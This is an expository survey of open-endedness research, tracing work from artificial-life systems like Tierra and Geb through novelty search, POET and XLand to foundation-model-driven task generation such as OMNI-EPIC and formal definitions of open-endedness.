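# Open-endedness research, from open-ended evolution to open-ended learning

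## Open-ended evolution in artificial life, 1991 to 2021

Open-endedness is the property of a process that keeps producing novel and meaningful results without settling into a final state. Biological evolution is the standard example, and human technology is probably another. Open-endedness researchers look for algorithms with the same property. Their work began in artificial life, the field that studies life by building systems, mostly in software, that behave like living ones. Artificial life researchers call their version of the goal open-ended evolution, or OEE. Machine learning researchers took up the problem later, first through novelty search, a method that rewards new behavior instead of progress toward a goal, and more recently with language models.

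Evolution on Earth has been producing new forms of life for about four billion years. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, cite an estimate of around a trillion species of microbes alone. Evolutionary programs stop producing new forms much sooner, and it is not obvious why, since they use the same basic method. A typical evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, each built from a string of symbols that serves as its genome. The program scores every candidate with a rule called a fitness function, lets the better ones leave more copies, puts random errors into the copies, and repeats. The errors supply variation, the scoring supplies selection, and the copying supplies inheritance. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, concluded from sixty years of such programs that these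 three processes are not enough for open-ended evolution. Most of the systems soon reach a roughly stable state, after which nothing qualitatively new appears.

### Tierra

The best-known early attempt to do better was Tierra, a system built by the biologist Thomas Ray. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) blamed the fitness function, arguing that if the programmer decides in advance what counts as success, evolution can only find what the programmer had in mind. Tierra has no such function. Its organisms are computer programs that copy themselves, and a program succeeds by leaving more copies.

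The programs run on a simulated computer with its own machine language. Ray kept the language to 32 instructions because almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code. All the programs share one block of memory, the "soup", with room for 60,000 instructions, and they take turns on the processor. A program can write only to its own stretch of memory, but it can read and execute the code of its neighbors. When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest and the most error-prone. Mutations come from random bit flips in memory and during copying.

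Ray seeded the soup with one hand-written program of 80 instructions. The program searched for marker patterns to find its beginning and end, subtracted their addresses to get its length, reserved a free block of that size and copied itself there. After about 400,000 executed instructions, about 375 copies had filled the soup.

Then parasites appeared. In one case, a single flipped bit turned the marker on the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring with no copying routine. Such a program cannot reproduce alone, but it can run the copying routine of a complete program next to it. The parasites multiplied until hosts grew scarce, then died back, and the hosts recovered, in the same cycles seen in predators and prey.

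Ray had not programmed any of the relationships that evolved between the programs. Hosts of 79 instructions evolved some resistance to parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that got around it. Hyperparasites exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite borrowed a hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and reset its record of its location and length, so the parasite copied the hyperparasite's genome from then on. This wiped out the parasites. In the nearly uniform population that followed, programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only beside others like themselves. Later, cheaters of 27 instructions evolved that sat between two cooperating programs and intercepted control as it passed from one to the other.

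Ray described these results as open-ended evolution, but his longest runs gave less support for that description. In runs of up to 2.86 billion instructions, with no built-in advantage for large or small programs, genome sizes stayed in the 80s for a long time, jumped abruptly to between about 400 and 800, and had not moved to a substantially different range by the time he wrote. Participants in a later workshop on open-ended evolution were more critical. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues wrote in the workshop report, *Open-Ended Evolution*, that every run eventually reached stasis, with only neutral variants still appearing.

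Carlo Maley's diagnosis in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999) was that, apart from the first parasites, Tierra's innovations tended to drive out what came before rather than open up unused resources, so the population turned over without expanding. Taylor pointed to the write protection, which keeps programs alive long enough to evolve but also isolates them and limits how they can affect one another.

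### Measuring evolutionary activity

Whether a system has stalled is hard to judge by eye, so in the 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed statistics to detect it. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) presented the version that became the field's test. The user first chooses a kind of component to follow, such as genotypes or, for fossils, taxonomic families. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. The count is a rough sign of adaptive value, on the assumption that useful components persist.

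The counters are used to calculate three quantities. Diversity, D, is the number of components present. Mean activity is the sum of all the counters divided by D. New activity is also a sum divided by D, but it includes only the counters that have just passed the age at which luck is no longer a good explanation for survival.

To find that age, the experimenter also runs a control, a neutral "shadow" of the real run. The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same number of births and deaths at the same moments, but it picks at random which individuals reproduce and which die, so nothing in it survives on merit. The threshold is the age at which a component is equally likely to come from either run. Subtracting the shadow's activity from the real run's leaves the activity due to selection.

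Bedau and colleagues then sorted systems by their long-run trends. They called a quantity unbounded only if its running maximum grows at least in proportion to time. This is stricter than the usual mathematical meaning, because a quantity that grows with the logarithm of time would count as bounded even though it rises without limit.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Placed there by Bedau and colleagues |
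|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | all shadow runs; Echo at extreme settings |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at intermediate mutation rates with frequent interaction |
| 3: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

In 1998, John Holland's Echo, a model of agents that fight and trade over resources and mate with each other, looked like a promising candidate for class 3, but it showed only class 1 and class 2 dynamics. Two fossil data sets, one of 7,111 families and one of 3,358 families of marine animals, did show class 3 dynamics. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system would do the same, and they ranked building one that did among the highest priorities of artificial life.

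The comparison is not quite even because Bedau and colleagues used a shadow only for Echo. For the fossils, they took a family's appearance in the record as sufficient evidence that it was well adapted. They acknowledged that recent rocks yield more fossils than old ones, which by itself would make diversity seem to rise. They also identified a deeper weakness, the "emergence" problem. The user must define the components before counting them, so the statistics cannot directly register kinds of component that nobody anticipated, which are arguably the most important innovations.

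Maley challenged the test by trying to pass it with a trivial model. In the third of his toy models, 32-bit strings spread over a grid of fixed target strings, and a string does better the more bits it matches. Diversity and mean activity both grew without bound. New activity was still below the shadow model's when the runs stopped, but it was rising while the shadow model's fell, so Maley extrapolated and declared his model the first artificial system with unbounded evolutionary activity. He reasoned that if bit-matching on a grid can pass, open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics capture.

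The more serious candidate was Geb, built by Alastair Channon. Its agents live on a 20-by-20 grid, and each has a neural network that grows from rules encoded in a variable-length genome. An agent can move forward, turn either way, and mate with or kill the agent in front of it. Selection comes entirely from these encounters. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) describes a typical run of six million time steps and more than 580 million reproductions. Channon counted as components the parts of the growth rules that agents actually used, and found positive new activity and mean activity that kept rising. Diversity could not keep rising because the grid holds at most 400 agents and each network at most 20 neurons. Channon therefore split class 3 and placed Geb in a variant, 3b, in which growth comes from the accumulated persistence of components rather than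 their number. Seventeen of his twenty runs behaved this way, and he attributed the three exceptions to the small population.

Channon presented Geb as the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test, then examined the test itself for faults. His main concern was that over millions of steps the shadow drifts into a population quite unlike the real one, so it is no longer a fair estimate of what chance would do to the real one. He revised the normalization to deal with this, and Geb passed the revised test too. Adam Stout and Lee Spector later tried to reach class 3 with deliberately unlifelike systems, but failed under the test with Channon's revision, which partly answers Maley.

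Channon could describe Geb's early agents, which spun in tight circles, killing and mating as they went, and the "rebels" that came next and turned to face them. He tried to analyze later agents but could say only that they differed from their predecessors. The measurements therefore indicate endless adaptation, but an observer cannot identify what is new. According to Taylor and colleagues, one other artificial system had reached class 3 by 2015, an ecosystem model by Peter-Paul Pichler, and to their knowledge nobody had applied the stricter version of the test to it.

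### Hallmarks and mechanisms

The report by Taylor and colleagues came out of the first workshop on open-ended evolution, held in York in July 2015. The participants concluded that there is more than one kind of open-ended evolution and that no single definition will cover them all. They also distinguished hallmarks, which are signs that an observer can record, from the mechanisms that produce them. The two had often been confused in earlier arguments.

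The York list groups its hallmarks under two headings, ongoing adaptive novelty and ongoing growth of complexity. The first includes new adaptations, new kinds of entities, major transitions (in which formerly independent reproducers become parts of a larger one, as cells did in animals) and improvements in the ability to evolve. The second includes growth in the complexity of either the organisms or their interactions. The activity statistics detect new adaptations but do not show what causes them. Separating hallmarks from their causes is useful in cases like novelty search, which generates new behaviors because its selection rule rewards them, so seeing the hallmark there reveals little about why it occurs in nature. Hallmarks and causes can overlap, however, since major transitions, for instance, can be both a kind of OEE and a cause of other kinds.

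The participants disagreed about mechanisms, which affects what researchers should build next. Nathaniel Virgo suggested that artificial systems might only need larger search spaces, larger populations, weaker selection and more computer time. Simon McGregor thought it sensible to presume that a system is unbounded until someone finds a reason it is not. Others held that existing systems lack some essential ingredient, in which case more computing power will only prolong the plateau.

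There is a little evidence on the effect of scale. Under David Ackley's criterion of indefinite scalability, adding memory or space should keep raising any ceiling a system hits. In 2019 Channon reported that the most complex individuals in Geb become more complex as the world and the limit on neurons grow together. But as Packard and colleagues note, complexity rose only with the logarithm of those limits. Each doubling of both adds the same fixed amount of complexity, so increasing scale alone looks like an inefficient approach.

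Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley had put the missing-ingredient view into testable form in 2014 by proposing four conditions they thought necessary for OEE. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world. And there must be no limit in principle on how large and complex they can become. Soros and Stanley built an artificial world, Chromaria, to test these conditions. Its creatures have colored bodies and can reproduce only after settling on a spot that matches their colors. A settled creature becomes part of the landscape that later ones can match. Runs with a condition removed fell short of the sustained evolution in the intact world. This is evidence that the conditions are necessary in one small world, but it doesn't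 show whether the four would be enough in any world.

Taylor claimed more in 2015. He listed five requirements and held that together they are sufficient as well as necessary:

1. individuals robust enough to survive until they reproduce
2. a medium that allows a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions
3. individuals able to produce offspring more complex than themselves
4. mutations that often lead from one viable individual to another
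5. a continuing drive to change, usually because other organisms are evolving too

Tierra meets some of these requirements only because its designer built them in. Its programs are robust because the operating system protects them, and the machinery that interprets their code is part of the simulated processor, which cannot evolve.

### Novelty that nobody finds interesting

Arend Hintze soon built a model that he said satisfied every proposed requirement for OEE, including Taylor's, but whose behavior he found underwhelming. Its agents walk across a grid following genomes made of three symbols (left, right and forward), and they receive more reward for visiting squares that few others visit. The genomes grew steadily more complex and varied. Hintze concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly and stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake.

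At the second workshop, in Cancún in 2016, Stanley and Soros had already argued that judging open-endedness is partly subjective, because it depends on what somebody finds interesting. (A definition from 2024 explicitly includes the observer.) After the third workshop, in Tokyo in 2018, an overview by Packard and six colleagues condensed the York list into four categories of ongoing generation: interesting new kinds of entities and interactions, the evolution of evolvability, major transitions, and semantic evolution, which is change in what a system's elements signify, such as the tags that people attach to photographs on a website. They admitted that "interesting" makes the first category vague. Bedau and others offered one way to make it more precise in their work on patents, where they count a new cluster of technologies as interesting if a learning algorithm running alongside the stream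 of patents can detect it. This also eases the emergence problem, because nobody has to name the components beforehand. The seven could not agree on the best way to categorize OEE, and they expected others to replace their scheme.

Tim Taylor's *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018), building on work by Wolfgang Banzhaf and others, grades novelty by how it relates to the model a scientist would write down to describe a system at the outset. Exploratory novelty fits within that model, as when a simulated creature grows limbs of a new length. Expansive novelty requires a new model but no new concepts, as when legged walking appears among creatures that had only slithered. Transformational novelty requires a new concept, as when something flies in a world where all movement had been on the ground. Two scientists who start from different models could therefore grade the same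 event differently.

With this scheme Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, replied to Hintze. He disputed that the model met his 2015 requirements, but his main point was that it can only ever be exploratory. Each gene stands directly for one move, and the world has no physics through which a sequence of moves could come to mean anything else. Better definitions of complexity would not change that. Taylor also insisted that reaching some chosen level of complexity and continuing to innovate are different goals. Tierra produced complex and diverse programs early on and then stopped, and it was the stopping, there and in other systems, that gave rise to OEE research. The reply seems right to me as far as Hintze's conclusion goes, though it

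## From novelty search to generated training worlds, 2008 to 2023

Hintze's agents earned more for visiting squares that few others visited, an idea that was already a decade old. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, connected the stalling of artificial worlds with a common problem in machine learning, where programs that optimize for a difficult goal often get stuck before reaching it. Their method, novelty search, replaces the fitness function with a score for behaving differently from earlier individuals.

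### Novelty search

The experimenter first decides how to describe behavior. In the best-known experiment, from Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, a simulated robot drives through a maze and its behavior is simply the place where it ends up. Two robots that reach the same corner by different routes therefore count as the same. An archive stores behaviors that were highly novel when they first appeared. The program compares each new robot with the archive and the current population, and calculates how sparse its neighborhood is:

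ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviors closest to x. In the maze, dist is the squared straight-line distance between two end points.

Suppose k is 3 and earlier robots stopped at (1,1), (2,1), (1,2) and (8,3). A new robot that stops at (2,2) has squared distances of 1, 1 and 2 to its three nearest neighbors, so its score is their average, about 1.3. Another that stops at (5,6) has squared distances of 18, 32 and 34, so it scores 28 and is much more likely to reproduce. If its score is above a set threshold, it also enters the archive, and later robots that stop near (5,6) score lower. The calculation doesn't use the goal's position. If the goal were at (2,3), just across a wall from the first robot, a search that rewards closeness to the goal would have scored the first robot higher.

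Lehman and Stanley built their mazes with dead ends of this kind. They ran the same evolutionary program with three selection rules: novelty, distance to the goal, and random choice.

| Maze | Runs solved by novelty | By distance to goal | By random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

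In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than picking parents at random. Even in the medium maze, it took about three times as many evaluations as novelty search. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), by other researchers, found the same pattern. In its most deceptive maze, novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and goal-directed search in none.

Lehman and Stanley tested whether novelty search depended on end position being a convenient description of behavior, since the whole task is to reach a certain place. They recorded up to 200 points along each robot's path instead, which made the space of behaviors enormously larger, and performance hardly changed. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, probably because robots in quite different parts of the maze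 now looked alike. For a simulated two-legged robot, novelty search also evolved controllers that walked significantly farther than those evolved for distance.

### Stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley explained these results with the idea of a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable without resembling it. For example, a robot may have to move away from the goal to get around a wall, but a search that rewards closeness to the goal discards robots that do this.

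Part of the inspiration for novelty search was Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's research group where visitors bred images. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set, and the site made mutated offspring from those. They could also continue from pictures that other people had published. Visitors had no common target, yet they produced recognizable skulls, butterflies and cars. Stanley bred a car from an alien face after its eyes began to look like wheels. Someone trying to make a car from the start would have had no reason to keep the face.

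*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the general argument that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful information a search gains by getting closer to it. The history of technology has many examples, such as the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. But people pick such examples with hindsight, so the examples show that some discoveries needed a detour, not how many detours lead nowhere.

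The main objection to novelty search is that when there are very many ways to be different, a search for difference can wander forever. In the maze with two walls removed, for example, a robot could keep earning novelty by stopping at new empty spots outside, without learning anything about mazes. Searching by distance to the goal did no better in that maze, so the result doesn't favor using the objective, but it does show how much novelty search had depended on the walls.

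One reply is to add a minimal criterion for reproduction, as Soros and Stanley did in Chromaria. In the open maze, the criterion could require the robot to stay inside the original boundary. This narrows the search without directing it toward the goal, but the experimenter has to know which behaviors are worth excluding.

Another reply is quality diversity, a family of algorithms that select for performance again, but only among similar individuals. A well-known example, MAP-Elites, divides the space of behaviors into cells and keeps the best individual found in each. A slow walker with an odd gait can survive because it doesn't compete with a fast walker that has a normal gait, and its offspring may later take over a different cell. Antoine Cully and colleagues used this approach to help robots recover quickly from damage. But the researcher still supplies the problem, so the search can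 run out of useful things to find.

### AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) made the automatic invention of problems part of a proposal for building general AI, by which he meant AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, had worked on quality diversity. He thought most AI researchers were following a "manual" path without saying so, discovering building blocks of intelligence such as attention, memory and planning one at a time and assuming that somebody would eventually put them together.

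He doubted that this last step would go well. His partial list already had dozens of building blocks, and nobody knew how many were missing. A component that works in one combination can fail in another, and a machine made of hundreds of interacting learned parts would be very hard to debug. He also worried that science mostly rewards small teams that publish several papers a year, whereas the assembly might need an effort like the Apollo program.

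An AI-generating algorithm would learn the parts instead. Clune divided the work into three pillars:

1. **Meta-learned architectures.** A search program designs the structure of the neural network.
2. **Meta-learned learning algorithms.** Training on many tasks produces a network that is itself good at learning new ones.
3. **Generated environments.** The system makes its own training tasks and presents them in a useful order.

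His evidence was partly historical. In computer vision, researchers first programmed systems by hand, then designed visual features by hand and let a program learn how to use them, and after about 2012 let networks learn everything. He expected learning algorithms to follow the same pattern. He also pointed to evolution, a simple process that produced human intelligence. This is good evidence that the approach can work in principle, but much weaker evidence about how much computation it would need, and Clune acknowledged that evolution used unfathomable amounts. He thought his path was more likely to succeed first, though he was highly uncertain, and he wanted researchers to pursue both. The language models that came soon afterward don't fit either path neatly, since people designed their architectures but most of their abilities came from training on human writing.

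Clune considered the third pillar the hardest and the least studied. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, generates new challenges only within one domain, so self-play at Go will never teach an agent to write poetry. Directly rewarding environments for making agents more intelligent would not work either. It would be like breeding bacteria for their scores on IQ tests, which all of them would fail, leaving no way to choose among them. Clune traced his interest in optimizing environments to a 2017 program by Jonathan Brant and Stanley, in which mazes and maze-solvers evolved together. A maze survived if at least one solver could get through it, and a solver survived if it could get through at least one maze.

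### POET

Clune and his colleagues at Uber had by then extended that idea. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, described an algorithm that invents obstacle courses and trains agents to cross them. Each agent is a neural network controlling a two-legged walker in a flat, side-on world. A short list of numbers defines each course, including the height of stumps, the width of gaps and the roughness of the ground. A run starts with one flat course and one untrained agent, then repeats these steps, though not all of them in every round:

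1. **Mutate.** Once an agent scores at least 200 on its course, the course can have offspring. POET copies the course's numbers and changes some of them by small fixed amounts.
2. **Filter.** POET keeps a new course only if the agent it starts with scores between 50 and 300 there. This minimal criterion removes courses that are hopeless or trivial for now.
3. **Rank.** The courses most unlike current and earlier ones get priority. When the population is full, the oldest courses make room.
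4. **Optimize.** Each agent trains on its own course. POET tries 512 randomly altered versions of the agent's network and shifts the network toward the versions that scored well.
5. **Transfer.** POET tries agents on each other's courses, both as they are and after one training step. An agent that beats the current one replaces it.

Brant and Stanley's program discarded any maze that no current solver could finish. POET's filter fixes this weakness by keeping a course that no agent can finish yet, as long as one has made reasonable progress on it.

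Wang and colleagues then tried other ways of solving courses that POET had invented and solved. Training an agent directly on a course with the same optimizer failed. A solution needed 230 points, but on three courses featuring gaps, rough ground and stumps, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. As in the deceptive maze, the agents got stuck by following the reward. They learned to walk up to a serious obstacle and stop, because a fall would lose them 100 points.

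The hand-built curriculum was a stronger baseline. It started on flat ground and moved the obstacles a little closer to the target difficulty each time the agent scored 200. Agents trained this way often solved targets in the easiest of three difficulty classes but did not match POET in the two harder ones.

Both comparisons somewhat favor POET, because every target was a course that POET had already solved. The curriculum also received only as much training as POET had used on the target and its direct ancestors, excluding the training used on POET's other branches. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance.

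The better evidence for stepping stones comes from running POET without transfer. It then solved no courses in the hardest class, although with transfer it had solved some in each of three runs. In one example of how transfer helps, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle on its knees, which worked well enough that it never improved. Its descendant on a course with stumps had to stand up to get over them. POET later copied the standing agent back to the flat course, where further training raised its score to 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling agent after the same amount of training.

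After about 20,000 iterations, POET had nearly stopped producing new solvable challenges, because the few numbers it used to describe terrain could represent only a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced those numbers with small neural networks of the type that drew Picbreeder's images. Each network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. As mutations add neurons and connections, the terrain can become more intricate.

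This change required a new way to measure novelty, since there was no longer a list of stump heights and gap widths to compare. Enhanced POET runs all current and past agents on a course, ranks them, and counts the course as novel if the ranking is unusual. An agent that walks with one leg raised, for example, might rank last on flat ground, where the gait wastes energy, and first among tall stumps. This measure works without any description of the obstacles. On the original terrain, the new measure required about 82% more computation to match the old one's results, while a stricter rule for accepting transfers saved about 20%.

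Wang and colleagues also introduced a measure of progress that counts the courses agents eventually solved, excluding any that were too easy or too hard when tested against every agent so far. The count flattened for the original POET, but for Enhanced POET it was still rising after 60,000 iterations. Growth slowed somewhat after 30,000, which they attributed to harder courses needing more training. They expected Enhanced POET to stall eventually too, because its walker can physically cross only so many kinds of ground.

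### XLand and AdA

POET produces specialists, each trained for its own course. DeepMind wanted one agent that could handle tasks it had never seen, so Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues built XLand, a family of three-dimensional games described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021).

A generator makes each XLand world by fitting together floor tiles and ramps, then placing players and movable objects. Nine-by-nine-tile worlds alone have more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. A game gives each player a goal made from simple relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something. The generator joins these relations with "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. There are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games with up to three alternative ways to score. A task combines a world, a game and the other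 players' strategies. It lasts 900 time steps, and the agent earns a point for every step in which its goal is met.

Most random tasks would teach the agent nothing, so the system tests each one before using it. It runs ten episodes with the agent and ten with a player that acts at random. The task passes if the agent rarely gets a high score but usually beats the random player by some margin, and if the random player does badly. These rules remove tasks that are too easy, too hard or winnable by luck. The thresholds change during training, because several agents train in parallel with different settings, and the better agents and their settings replace the worse ones.

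Stooke and colleagues trained five generations in this way, with each new generation first imitating the best agent of the last. The final agent, which had trained on about 700,000 games, scored at least one point out of 900 on every held-out task that a person could solve. A more informative comparison used the best scores of other trained agents as the standard. The final agent reached 112% of that standard on the median game, and at least 82% on nine games out of ten. In one set of experiments, performance dropped by about 65% without task selection.

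People had written 42 of the held-out tasks, including hide and seek and capture the flag. In one test world with no ramp to the upper floor, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge. The agent then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had been looking for a ramp or just moving things around because it was stuck.

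*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) introduced AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. AdA could practice a new task, whereas the earlier XLand agent mostly had to succeed without practice. The paper also added hidden rules to XLand, so that bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent has to find such rules by experiment. It gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, but its network weights stay fixed, so any learning during the task happens in the network's memory. This is Clune's second pillar, and an automatic curriculum supplies much of the third.

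AdA learned unfamiliar, human-written tasks within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. The Adaptive Agents Team found that larger networks, longer memory and a richer set of training tasks all improved adaptation. The curriculum again favored tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. One version kept an archive of the tasks on which the agent seemed to have the most room to improve, and replaced the least useful task whenever it found a better one.

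The new XLand had more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, but AdA's progress still slowed. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) judged that AdA's novelty began to plateau after about a month of training. They based this on the original results, not on a longer run, and attributed the plateau to both the size of the network and the limited richness of the tasks. They thought AdA would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended with ten times the computation. They expected POET to stop being open-ended too, once its agents could solve every possible terrain.

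A bigger network might have postponed the plateau, but the number of tasks doesn't reliably show how much there is to learn. People had fixed the basic elements of each system. Enhanced POET could keep generating new landscapes, but its agents could only walk across them. XLand could combine "near", "holding" and "seeing" in a vast number of ways, but it could not add a relation that its designers had left out. In Taylor's terms, all the novelty was exploratory, because the agents kept meeting new arrangements of a world whose basic description never changed.

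## Open-ended systems built on foundation models, 2022 to 2026

Novelty search, POET and XLand all relied on hand-written formulas to judge what was new or worth practicing. Such formulas can't separate interesting differences from trivial ones. A household robot rewarded for learning new tasks could keep laying out silverware in slightly different positions forever, because each arrangement is new and learnable, even though almost none is worth learning.

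Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used as a base for other systems, seemed to offer a solution. Language models are one example. The training data include much writing about what people find exciting or dull, so a program can prompt a foundation model to choose the next task. These models can also replace random mutation. Hughes and colleagues note that by 2022, Joel Lehman and others were using language models to make meaningful changes to text and programs.

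### Choosing interesting tasks

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) combined two filters for choosing an agent's next training task. The first is learning progress. The program keeps a fast and a slow running average of the agent's success rate on each task, and favors tasks where the two differ. If success has recently climbed from 10% to 40%, the fast average is well above the slow one, and the agent practices that task often. The two averages are the same for tasks the agent always fails or has already mastered.

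The second filter is a model of interestingness, a foundation model that receives a list of tasks the agent already does well and picks out which of the remaining tasks people would find worth pursuing. The program then multiplies the chance of practicing any boring task by 0.001.

The main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues took 15 useful tasks, such as collecting wood, and added 90 versions that repeat a task a set number of times, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. A second test, BabyAI, is a grid world with instructions like "go to a red ball". The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs, where learning a task means succeeding at least 20% of the time.

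| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, useful tasks (of 15) | Crafter, useful tasks and repeats (of 105) | BabyAI (of 1,364) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Learning progress alone | 9 | 55 | 4 |
| Learning progress and interestingness | 14 | 82 | 8 |

Surprisingly, the agent that mostly skipped the repetitive tasks also learned more of them, probably because the harder useful tasks require collecting the same materials several times.

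The test was fairly easy for the language model, since Zhang and colleagues had made the boring tasks themselves and repeats are easy to recognize. The result also held when the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of useful ones. But replacing the language model with an oracle that already knew which tasks were interesting made almost no difference, so the Crafter results can't show how well the model would judge less obvious cases.

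### Writing the environments as code

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, tried to get past the fixed building blocks of systems like XLand by having a language model write each new environment in Python. In principle, the code could describe anything a computer can simulate. The system keeps an archive of solved and failed tasks and repeats five steps:

1. **Propose.** The program picks an archived task at random and finds the ones most like it. A language model reads these and suggests a new task in plain English.
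2. **Write.** A language model turns the suggestion into code for the simulated world, the reward and the end of an attempt. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
3. **Compare.** A model of interestingness checks the new task against its closest relatives in the archive and discards it if it adds too little.
4. **Train.** An agent practices the task, starting from the network that solved the most similar earlier one.
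5. **Check.** A separate piece of generated code decides whether the agent succeeded. If it failed, the language model revises the environment. After several failures, the task goes into the archive as failed.

In one run, after agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross that too. When an agent could not push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

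Faldor and colleagues ran the system for 200 rounds without any training, assuming that agents could solve every task. The tasks spread from kicking balls to delivering objects and crossing moving platforms, and they covered a wider range than in runs without the archive or without the model of interestingness. The five runs with real training were short. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe most fully, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6.

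OMNI-EPIC measured progress with Enhanced POET's count of solved challenges, but included only tasks that a foundation model rated as interesting. The count kept rising until the runs ended. However, this measure favors a system that already uses such a model to choose its tasks. The success checks were also unreliable, agreeing with human judges only 72.7% of the time, so the robot probably hadn't learned some of the tasks counted as solved. The range of possible tasks was much larger than in XLand, but people had still set its limits, since every environment ran in the same physics simulator with a robot that had six possible actions.

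Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) raise a more basic doubt about borrowing human taste in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. They accept that the method works in practice, but point out that what a person would want to learn next may not be what helps an artificial learner, which has different knowledge and learns differently. Human taste may be least useful in fields that people haven't explored, which is where an open-ended system would matter most.

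### A definition with an observer

Hughes and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, tried to say exactly what such systems are aiming for. In their definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂ and so on. An artifact can be anything the system makes, such as an image, a program or a trained agent. An observer studies the artifacts up to time t and then predicts a later one, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad the prediction is, and E stands for its average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

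- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Aircraft design illustrates both novelty and learnability. Someone who stopped following aviation in 1910 would predict the planes of 1930 badly and the jets of 1960 even worse, which makes the designs novel. Someone who kept up until 1950 would make a better guess about the jets, which makes the designs learnable as well.

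An imaginary television that shows only static illustrates why the definition requires novelty as well as learnability. Suppose each pixel takes one of ten shades at random. The observer soon learns to give each shade a 10% chance. After that, frame 1,000,000 is no harder to predict than frame 1,001, so the static is no longer novel.

The second television has a remote control that keeps switching it to a new channel with an arbitrary pattern of noise. This system is novel because the channels are always new, but it isn't learnable because having watched fifty channels doesn't help anyone predict the fifty-first.

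Like the first television, a foundation model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, because an observer who can model the dataset will eventually know what to expect. The model can still look open-ended to a person, because people can't remember everything in a broad dataset. Hughes and colleagues also allow that the argument weakens if developers keep retraining the model on new data, or if a surrounding program keeps feeding it new discoveries. They recommend building systems with such a program.

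In 2023, Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham doubted that open-endedness can be quantified at all, and Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree. The definition by Hughes and colleagues avoids choosing one measure of novelty for every system, but the observer must fix the loss function beforehand, without knowing the system, and anything the loss function doesn't measure is left out. Bedau and colleagues had a similar problem with evolutionary activity, because the user had to name the components before counting them.

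Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could go on producing novel and learnable behavior without getting better at anything. They ask instead how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts, θ. The "bit-equivalent" of an average reward ρ is

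B_ρ = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A with an average reward of at least ρ.

I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the action, which is roughly how much the choice of action depends on knowing the facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose average bit-equivalent grows at least in proportion to time.

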